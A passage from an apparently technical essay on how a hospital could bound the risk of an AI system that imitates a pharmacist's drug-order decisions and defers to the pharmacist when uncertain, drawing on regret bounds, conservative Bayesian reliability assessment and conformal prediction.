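For the hospital's original class of deterministic models, the unanimity rule is much better, since it guarantees no errors with at most 999 queries. Plaut and colleagues' algorithm is useful for classes that the unanimity rule can't handle, but its guarantee weakens quickly as the number of input dimensions n rises. Its regret bound shrinks like T^(−1/(2n+1)), and its number of queries grows like T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). The table gives these values for a million orders, ignoring constants and logarithms.

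| Numbers describing each order | Regret | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 100,000 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 370,000 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 700,000 |

A drug order needs far more than one number to describe it. With ten numbers, the pharmacist would still handle about 70% of the orders, and the limit on the added risk would be thousands of times the hospital's target. Even with one number, the same formula gives a limit of 1 in 10,000 only at a trillion orders.

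A longer period helps because the designer sets p and the maximum distance for the whole period in advance. An imitator set up for a million orders doesn't become safer by running past a million.

The paper also contains a second algorithm, for inputs described by one number, whose bound has explicit constants. The algorithm divides the range into short intervals, queries once in each and reuses the answer. When it has used an interval many times, it splits the interval in half and queries again. For the pharmacist with a cut-off dose, suppose doses are scaled to run from 0 to 1 and L equals 1. The designer can then set the interval length so that the added risk over a million orders is at most 1 in 10,000, but the limit on queries is exactly one million, so the algorithm could query on every order. For a billion orders and the same risk limit, the algorithm makes at most about 32 million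 queries, or 3% of the total.

This algorithm works even if an adversary picks the doses, whereas the unanimity rule might then query forever. The algorithm can stop querying because it allows a small risk near the cut-off.

### When similar orders have opposite consequences

Plaut and colleagues also show that their algorithm needs local generalization. Suppose the right action is the same everywhere except in one secret section of the range, and any wrong action causes a catastrophe. This class has a VC dimension of only two, and the orders are spread evenly across the range. With a million orders, 10,000 queries and 100,000 sections, the system has about a 90% chance of never querying in the secret section. About ten orders will fall there, and the system can't tell which ones. As the number of orders grows, any system that queries on a share of them tending to zero becomes almost certain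 to cause a catastrophe.

This result assumes that either action can be catastrophic. The hospital's claim covers only lethal approvals, so an imitator could satisfy it by rejecting every doubtful order. But refusing insulin can also kill a patient, and if the claim covered wrongful refusals too, the theorem's assumption would hold.

Local generalization looks doubtful for methotrexate. Orders for weekly and daily use may differ by one word, yet approving the first is safe and approving the second may be lethal. Plaut and colleagues answer that distance can be measured in any suitable description of the situation. If the danger of a spot on an X-ray jumps at 3 mm, a good description would put spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm far apart.

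Such a description would strongly support the hospital's claim. The payoff is 0 or 1, depending on whether an approval is a lethal one that the pharmacist would never have made. Suppose that whenever copying the pharmacist's answer from one order to another would cause such an approval, the two orders are farther apart than the maximum distance over which the algorithm copies answers. Then the algorithm never makes such an approval, and the risk is zero over any number of orders, whichever policy the pharmacist follows.

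Showing that the description has this property is difficult. With one input dimension and a million orders, the maximum distance is 0.0001, but with ten dimensions it is about 0.27, so dangerous differences would need to be very large. The description must also include everything that matters. If it leaves out what patients take at home, an order for trimethoprim looks the same for a patient on methotrexate as for anyone else, so the distance between the two orders is zero and no choice of L can make the assumption true.

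The algorithm needs only the distance from a new case to the nearest relevant query, not the full description. A program that detects unfamiliar inputs might supply that distance. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in a later paper, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, that detecting such inputs perfectly is still a major open problem.

### Earning reward where mistakes are permanent

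The later paper extends the guarantee to systems that must achieve something as well as avoid catastrophe. Like Kosoy's, its setting allows for traps.

Some earlier definitions of regret count a system as successful even after it falls into a trap, because they compare its actions with the best available from its current state. Once it is trapped, every action is equally bad. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues instead compare the system's total reward with what the demonstrator would have earned from the same starting point, so a system that falls into a trap incurs a very large regret.

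The proof starts with any algorithm that predicts well when given every correct answer, and modifies it to learn from random queries alone. It then adds the distance check, which turns a good predictor into a system that avoids catastrophe. Finally, it shows that if this system's total added risk is at most r in every environment that meets the assumptions, its loss of reward over T steps is at most (T + 1) × r. This is because a system that nearly always avoids irreversible differences from the demonstrator will pass through nearly the same states and earn nearly the same reward.

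The rates differ slightly from those of the first paper. For a million steps and one input dimension, again ignoring constants and logarithms, the added risk is about 0.03 and the number of queries is about 32,000. With ten dimensions, they are about 0.5 and 530,000. According to the paper, its bounds are "only barely sublinear" when there are many dimensions, but starting with a set of recorded decisions could improve them considerably.

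Kosoy's system can eventually outperform its demonstrator, because the demonstrator only has to be safe and occasionally take the best action. The later paper guarantees only that its system will do nearly as well as the demonstrator, but this guarantee allows infinitely many states and needs no prior over hypotheses.

### What worst-case bounds still assume about the person

A worst-case guarantee covers everyone in the class, but the designer chooses the class. Both papers by Plaut and colleagues assume that the demonstrator follows a fixed, deterministic policy from a known class, so they don't cover a pharmacist who approves a borderline dose 70% of the time. A pharmacist who becomes stricter after a safety alert is covered only if the alert is part of the input. Local generalization is also an assumption about the person, because it depends on which orders the pharmacist treats differently.

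An assessor therefore needs evidence about the pharmacist before accepting a worst-case bound. The bound removes the need to estimate w, but the assessor still has to establish realizability and may have to check similarity as well. That may be a good trade for 1,000 readable sets of rules, but for a large neural network, justifying a distance between orders could be as hard as justifying a prior weight.

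Some of these bounds are also averages. Theorem 5.2 limits the expected regret, averaged over the algorithm's random draws and, in one case, the random inputs. For a pharmacist who would never make a lethal approval, an expected regret of 0.01 could mean a risk of about 1% in every run, or a risk of about 63% in one run out of a hundred and none in the rest. The hospital can still use the theorem for its claim, because R(d) is also a probability over these draws with the pharmacist held fixed.

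The most serious practical objection is that worst-case safety may require constant querying. Theorem 4.1 shows this is unavoidable for some classes, and the example of the single lethal combination shows it can happen with deterministic models and no noise. A vendor could avoid it by choosing a smaller class, but a smaller class is more likely to leave out the real pharmacist.

### A strict limit on harm and an average for queries

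The hospital can require the limit on lethal approvals to hold for every pharmacist in the class, while accepting an estimate of the number of queries that is only a mean over the prior.

The theory gives some support for treating errors and deferrals separately. *Online Learning with Abstention* (2017) describes KWIK as the case of its framework in which an error has infinite loss and an abstention has finite loss, provided that the learner sees the correct answer at every step. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues keep regret and queries as separate objectives because they see no clear way to weigh one against the other.

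Unlike a lethal approval, an unnecessary query is recoverable. If each query takes a minute, 100,000 would take about 1,700 hours, or roughly a year of one person's work. That is expensive, but the hospital can hire help or cancel the contract.

Queries are also easy to count. Suppose the vendor's mean is 5,000 queries per million orders, but one unusual model would lead to 400,000. If the pharmacist matches that model, the hospital will probably notice within a week or two that the imitator is querying far more often than the vendor promised. If the same model carried a 1 in 20 risk of a lethal approval, the hospital could run the system for years without seeing any sign of that risk.

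Under this policy, the designer can still use the prior to choose the rule with the fewest expected queries from those that meet the safety limit for everyone. A bad prior then wastes the pharmacist's time without endangering patients. The top-set imitator already fits this policy, even if the pharmacist is inconsistent, because its bound of α/w is the same for all 1,000 models when their weights are equal.

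The two standards can conflict if the hospital caps queries. In an earlier version of their first paper, Plaut and colleagues considered a system that stops querying when it reaches a cap. If it would make g queries on average over T orders, they set the cap at √(gT), and the chance of reaching it is at most √(g/T). This is harmless in the long run if g grows more slowly than T. But for a million orders and 100,000 expected queries, the cap is about 316,000, and the upper bound on the chance of reaching it is 32%. Once the cap was reached, the imitator would act without asking, and its safety guarantee would no longer apply. The safety case should therefore require that all further orders go to the pharmacist once the cap is reached.

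The hospital could also always send certain orders to the pharmacist. *Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback* studies learners for which abstaining is an acceptable long-term choice, and compares them with a competitor that abstains regularly but makes few mistakes. If one order in 500 is for methotrexate, sending all of them to the pharmacist would add 2,000 queries per million orders. This would prevent the imitator from approving daily methotrexate even if every model in the class were wrong about it, but it would not protect against dangers that nobody had listed.

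All of this depends on the pharmacist answering queries as carefully as they would make the decisions without the imitator. If an unexpected rush of queries leaves them ten seconds for each, they may approve orders they would otherwise have refused. The hospital can accept an average for the total number of queries, but it needs a strict limit on how many reach the pharmacist in one shift, with the excess waiting or going to a second pharmacist.

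## Pessimistic priors and evidence from the person

A rule that is safe for everyone in the class may send too many orders to the pharmacist, and the hospital may then have to rely on a prior. An assessor can rely on the prior less by stating only a few defensible beliefs and accepting the worst conclusion that fits them. Records of the pharmacist's decisions can also replace some of these beliefs.

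### The least favourable prior

Conservative Bayesian inference lets engineers assess safety-critical software using only a few beliefs about its unknown failure rate. A standard Bayesian analysis would require a full prior over every value that rate could have. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) argues that assessors can rarely justify a full prior. A prior chosen for mathematical convenience adds assumptions that nobody has defended, and these can determine the result when the software has failed rarely or never.

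Suppose the hospital runs the imitator silently while the pharmacist still decides every order. A failure is a lethal order that the pharmacist refuses but the imitator would have approved. The target of 1 in 10,000 over a million orders requires a failure rate of at most 1 in 10 billion per order, and the hospital wants to be 95% confident of meeting it. After reviewing the proof and the software, the assessor is 90% confident that the rate is at most 1 in a trillion. They have no opinion about how the other 10% of the probability is distributed over higher rates.

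Many priors fit this single belief, and the method finds the one that supports the hospital's claim least:

- It places the 90% at exactly 1 in a trillion. A lower rate would make a failure-free record slightly more likely, so the record would count more in the imitator's favour.
- It places the 10% just above 1 in 10 billion. A rate of 1 in 1,000 would be easy to rule out, but a rate that barely misses the target is hard to distinguish from one that meets it.
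- It then updates as usual. After n orders without a failure, the two weights are proportional to 0.9 × (1 − 10⁻¹²)ⁿ and 0.1 × (1 − 10⁻¹⁰)ⁿ, and the confidence is the first divided by their sum.

After a billion failure-free orders, confidence rises only from 90% to 91%. It reaches 95% after about 7.5 billion. A standard test without a prior would need 30 billion, so using the assessor's prior belief reduces the number of orders needed by three quarters. But an assessor who started with only 10% confidence would need about 52 billion. No number of failure-free orders would support a claimed failure rate below 1 in a trillion, because the assessor stated no belief about rates below that.

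### From vehicles to software

Zhao, Salako and colleagues applied the method to self-driving cars. American drivers had about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles in 2013. A RAND study had calculated that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show, with 95% confidence, that it was as safe as those drivers. With their method, an assessor who is already 90% confident that the cars are 100 times safer needs only 69 million miles, while one who is 10% confident needs 476 million. Waymo's cars had driven a little over 20 million miles on public roads at the time.

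The researchers also asked how far a record in one city supports a claim about another. Suppose the cars have driven 69 million miles in the first city without a fatality. An assessor who is 99% sure that they are no more dangerous in the second city needs another 19 million miles there. One who is 80% sure needs 170 million, which is more than the first city required, because the strong initial belief applied only to the first city. A hospital would face a similar problem if the vendor offered a clean record from work with a different pharmacist.

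*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a later development called confidence bootstrapping, in which developers deploy vehicles in stages and use safe operation so far to support a prediction for a limited future period. This keeps the risk low while evidence is scarce. A hospital could do the same by starting with a single ward.

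### Each claim has its own worst prior

Zhao, Salako and colleagues warn that a prior that is pessimistic about one claim can be optimistic about another. Suppose the assessor must also find the highest average failure rate consistent with a billion failure-free orders. The worst prior for that question places the doubtful 10% at about 1 in a billion, a rate that is high but still consistent with the record. If the assessor reuses this prior for the hospital's claim, the confidence comes out at 96% instead of the 91% given by the correct worst prior, and the hospital accepts the system.

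Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, make the same point when they call this kind of conservatism "relative, not absolute". They solve the problem for a different claim, that the software will handle its next m tasks without failure, allowing any number of stated beliefs and past failures.

One comparison starts with a uniform prior, which treats all failure rates between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Under this prior, an assessor needs 4,602 failure-free tasks to support a 99% probability that the next 46 will also succeed. The comparison then keeps only the total weight that the uniform prior gives to each of three ranges of failure rates, and uses the worst prior with those totals. That prior requires between 39,000 and 47,000 failure-free tasks, depending on where the ranges are divided. The other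 details of the uniform prior therefore reduce the required testing roughly tenfold, although the assessor might have no evidence for them.

Stating too few beliefs can make the method useless. If the software has failed once and the assessor has divided the possible rates into only two ranges, the worst-case probability of future success is zero, however many successes there have been. Salako and Muhammad don't consider this too pessimistic, because the stated beliefs allow for software that nearly always fails.

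The hospital could also ask about the next million orders instead of the failure rate. Suppose the assessor is 90% sure that the imitator can never fail in this way, and has no opinion about its failure rate if it can. The worst-case probability of a failure in the next million orders then falls below 1 in 10,000 after about 390 million failure-free orders. That is far fewer than 7.5 billion, partly because this probability averages over the assessor's uncertainty about the rate. At 200 orders a day, reaching 390 million would still take over 5,000 years.

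### From failure rates to models of people

Part of the method carries over to the 1,000 models of a pharmacist. Suppose the vendor has calculated the imitator's risk with each model. The assessor will say only that at least 99% of the prior weight belongs to 900 models of pharmacists who follow the national dosing rules. The highest risk among those 900 is 1 in 50,000, and the highest among the other 100 is 1 in 500. The worst prior the assessor's claim allows puts 99% of its weight on the riskiest model in the first group and 1% on the riskiest in the second. The mean risk under that prior is about 1 in 25,000, which is within the hospital's limit.

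The assessor now has to defend only the 99%, not the individual weights. If the assessor stated no beliefs, the worst prior would put all the weight on the most dangerous model, and the mean would equal the worst-case risk of 1 in 500. If the assessor stated every weight, the result would be the ordinary mean. Conservative inference covers everything between these two cases and reduces the need to find one prior that satisfies every reader. But the result is still a mean, and the hospital's pharmacist may be one of the 100 with a risk of up to 1 in 500.

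Learning from records is harder with models of people than with failure rates. A failure rate is a single number, and a failure-free record always favours lower rates. A model of a pharmacist also predicts thousands of harmless decisions, and the evidence from these can outweigh the little evidence there is about lethal ones.

Suppose the assessor specifies only that 90% of the prior weight is on models in which the pharmacist would never approve methotrexate for daily use. The pharmacist then approves 70 of 100 borderline doses. The worst prior consistent with that specification puts the 90% on a safe model that gave each dose a 0.5 probability of approval, and the 10% on a dangerous model that gave each a 0.7 probability. The dangerous model fits the record about 3,700 times better, so confidence that the pharmacist would refuse daily methotrexate falls from 90% to about 0.2%, even though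 none of the 100 orders was for methotrexate.

The assessor can prevent this by stating a more detailed belief, for example that in every group of models with the same routine habits, at least 90% of the weight is on those that would refuse. Confidence then stays at 90% or more after routine orders, but only orders that safe and dangerous models would respond to differently can be relied on to raise it.

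An advantage of working with the failure rate is that its true value must lie between 0 and 1, while all 1,000 models may be wrong. But the basic method assumes that the rate stays the same, and the imitator's rate can jump when a model leaves its top set, as in the earlier example with two wrong models.

### Records of one pharmacist

A failure-free record gives an upper limit on the failure rate even without a prior. If the rate is r and the decisions are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n decisions is (1 − r)ⁿ, or about e^(−rn). This falls to 5% when rn is about 3, so after n decisions without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate is about 3/n. RAND's figure of 275 million miles comes from the same rule.

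A pharmacist who made 200 decisions every day would take about 400,000 years to make the 30 billion that the hospital's target requires.

A real pharmacist might make 1.8 million decisions in a 40-year career. If the imitator agreed with every one, the upper limit on its failure rate would be about 1 in 600,000. At that limit, it would still make an average of 1.7 lethal approvals per million orders, while the hospital allows only a 1 in 10,000 chance of any in that many orders. The records of 17,000 such careers would provide enough data to establish a sufficiently low average rate across those people, but they wouldn't establish this pharmacist's own rate.

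Concentrating the testing on dangerous orders helps. If daily methotrexate, which makes up 1 in 50,000 orders, were the only danger, the imitator could approve at most 1 in 200,000 daily methotrexate orders and still meet the target. To show this, the imitator would have to refuse every one of about 600,000 invented orders. A computer could run that test quickly, but the pharmacist, checking 200 orders a day, would need about eight years to confirm that each one should be refused.

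The 3/n rule may be too optimistic, because it assumes that decisions are independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, studied what happens when the assessor doubts this. One of their examples uses the target for a safety system at Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station, at most one failure in 10,000 demands. They gave a 5% prior probability to failures tending to cluster. As failure-free tests accumulated, the conservative confidence rose to a peak and then fell towards zero.

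This happens because a very long clean record is also what an assessor would expect if all the tests were easy in the same way. For example, the hospital's orders might all come from a quiet year with experienced doctors. Software that may be perfect is an exception, and Salako and Zhao show in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) that confidence in it keeps rising, but only up to a limit. By their formula, if an assessor is 70% sure the software is perfect and gives clustering a 5% probability, their worst-case confidence can never exceed about 93%.

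Records alone therefore can't support the hospital's claim. Pre-training on the pharmacist's decisions has the same problem, because too few of them involve lethal orders. The safety case also needs an assumption that connects decisions about ordinary orders to decisions about lethal ones, such as that the model class contains the pharmacist. The records can test parts of that assumption.

### Using records to decide when to query

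A much smaller set of records can help the imitator decide when to query. Conformal prediction, which needs no prior, turns a model's predictions into sets of plausible answers and limits how often a set leaves out the true answer. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, describe a simple version that trains the model on one part of the data and calibrates on the rest.

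Suppose the hospital has trained a model of the pharmacist and kept 999 of the pharmacist's other decisions for calibration. Each decision's score is one minus the probability the model gave it, so surprising decisions have high scores. For an error rate of 1%, the hospital uses the 990th smallest score as a threshold. If this is 0.85, the set for a new order contains every answer the model gives a probability of at least 0.15.

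The guarantee requires the recorded orders and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that every sequence of the 1,000 is equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so it has at least a 99% chance of being within the threshold. This holds even if the model is poor, because a poor model has a high threshold and so produces larger sets.

*No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) uses such sets to decide when a system should act. If the set contains one answer, the system accepts it, and otherwise it defers to a human expert. With the hospital's threshold, an imitator would approve an order if the model assigned a probability of 0.9 to the pharmacist approving it, because rejection, at 0.1, would be too unlikely to be in the set. At 0.8, the set would contain both answers, and the imitator would query the pharmacist.

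The 1% error rate is for all orders, but errors occur only when the imitator acts alone, because a set that contains both answers can't be wrong. If the imitator acts alone on half of the orders, its error rate on those can be 2%.

The 3/n rule limits conformal prediction too. For an error rate of 1 in 10 billion, the hospital would need about 10 billion calibration decisions. With fewer, the method sets the threshold at infinity, so every prediction set contains both answers and the imitator queries on every order.

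### Averages over people and over orders

The guarantee for the 1% error rate is called marginal coverage, because it holds on average over new cases. Barber and colleagues give the example of a doctor whose predictions are always wrong for patients under 25 but still have 95% marginal coverage, because they are right more than 95% of the time for older patients. Conditional coverage would require the same accuracy for every patient, whatever their age, symptoms and history.

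The imitator's error rate is an average over people and over orders. If the vendor calibrates the imitator on equal numbers of decisions by 50 pharmacists, it could have an overall error rate of 1% and be wrong about half of one pharmacist's decisions. Calibrating only on the hospital's own pharmacist removes that problem. But the 1% is still an average over that pharmacist's orders, and the imitator could be wrong about every order for daily methotrexate, since these are only 1 in 50,000.

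Exact conditional coverage is impossible without assumptions about the data. Barber and colleagues restate earlier proofs that any method with this property must give intervals of infinite average length at almost every point that does not have a positive probability of its own. This is because, without an assumption of smoothness, nobody can exclude a sudden change at exactly the case in question. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) states more generally that the prediction sets must be trivial when the features that describe a case are continuous. For the hospital, a trivial set would contain both answers, so the imitator would have to query.

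The exception for points with positive probability resembles the requirement that the pharmacist's model have positive prior weight. An order can have its own calibration record only if it recurs in exactly the same form, including the dose and the patient's age and kidney function.

Barber and colleagues then tried a weaker requirement, that the coverage hold for every group making up at least a share δ of cases. A simple way to meet it is to multiply the permitted error rate by δ. For a 1% error rate in a group that makes up 1 in 50,000 orders, the overall error rate must be at most 1 in 5 million. This is the same calculation as dividing a mean by w, with the group's share of the orders in place of the person's prior weight. Barber and colleagues prove that when the features are continuous, no method can do essentially better for all such groups without further assumptions.

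A hospital can do better if it chooses a limited collection of groups in advance, such as one for each high-risk drug. Barber and colleagues give a method that guarantees coverage within each group and produces useful sets when the collection is simple compared with the amount of data. But calibrating orders for daily methotrexate separately at 1% would take at least 99 such orders. At 200 orders a day, the hospital would need almost 70 years to collect them.

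### Calibrating queries to an expert who changes

Robotics researchers have used conformal methods to decide when a robot should ask for help. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) describes a robot that checks its possible actions with a vision-language model. The user chooses an error budget, and calibration produces sets of actions that contain the correct one with probability at least one minus that budget. The robot uses these sets to choose between acting and asking.

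Conformal calibration can also control the number of queries rather than errors. *Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction* (Firouzkouhi, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann, 2025) measures how far each situation is from the nearest ones an expert has already labelled. The imitator completes a training run on its own, then queries the expert about the situations that were farther away than a threshold. The designer picks a target query rate, and calibration on the imitator's early runs sets the threshold. In simulated robot tasks, the imitator performed at least as well as the expert with up to 96% fewer queries than a standard method that asks about every situation.

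The researchers acknowledge that the formal guarantee doesn't strictly apply, because the imitator changes as it learns and successive situations are related. They call the guarantee an "idealized reference". The hospital could use the method to help plan the pharmacist's workload, where it could recover from a wrong estimate, but the method doesn't limit lethal approvals.

People also change, which may make a fixed threshold out of date. *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (Zhao, Simmons and colleagues, 2024) lets the threshold change during use. The robot puts an interval around each predicted action. When the expert gives feedback, the interval grows if the expert's action fell outside it and shrinks slightly otherwise. The robot asks for help when the interval becomes too wide. The expert doesn't give feedback at every step, so the method corrects for how likely feedback was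 at each one.

In one simulation, a robot learned to carry a cup to the place an expert preferred, and the expert then switched to a different place. With the interval method, the share of steps on which the expert intervened rose immediately from about 20% to about 60%. With a method that relied on disagreement among several trained models, it stayed near 30%. After the switch, the intervals missed the expert's action at most 40% of the time, compared with 100% for the disagreement method. The two methods performed similarly when the expert did not change. A real robot arm that wiped a whiteboard also asked for more help after its human teacher switched from straight strokes to zigzags.

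This method calibrates to one particular expert, and its guarantee covers any sequence of cases, including those in which the expert changes. But the guarantee is only that the share of misses approaches the chosen level in the long run, and real deployments are finite, as Zhao, Simmons and colleagues note. At a level of 1%, a million orders could include 10,000 misses, and those could include all 20 or so orders for daily methotrexate. The method also detects a change through its own misses. A robot that puts a cup in the wrong place can try again, but if the pharmacist has just stopped approving a dangerous dose, the first miss could be a lethal approval.

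Even the independent feedback in these experiments would take a lot of staff time in a hospital. The simulated expert intervened at random on 20% of steps, whether or not the robot asked. At that rate, the pharmacist would have to make 200,000 decisions for a million orders.

Some changes are predictable. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) proposes a system that considers the time or the expert's current state when deciding whether to defer. An expert might get worse over the course of a morning, for example, and recover after lunch and a walk. The hospital could use such a system to hold non-urgent queries until the pharmacist has rested. But the paper judges both the machine and the expert by whether they give the correct answer, such as the right diagnosis, whereas the hospital's claim excludes the pharmacist's own errors, including those made when tired.
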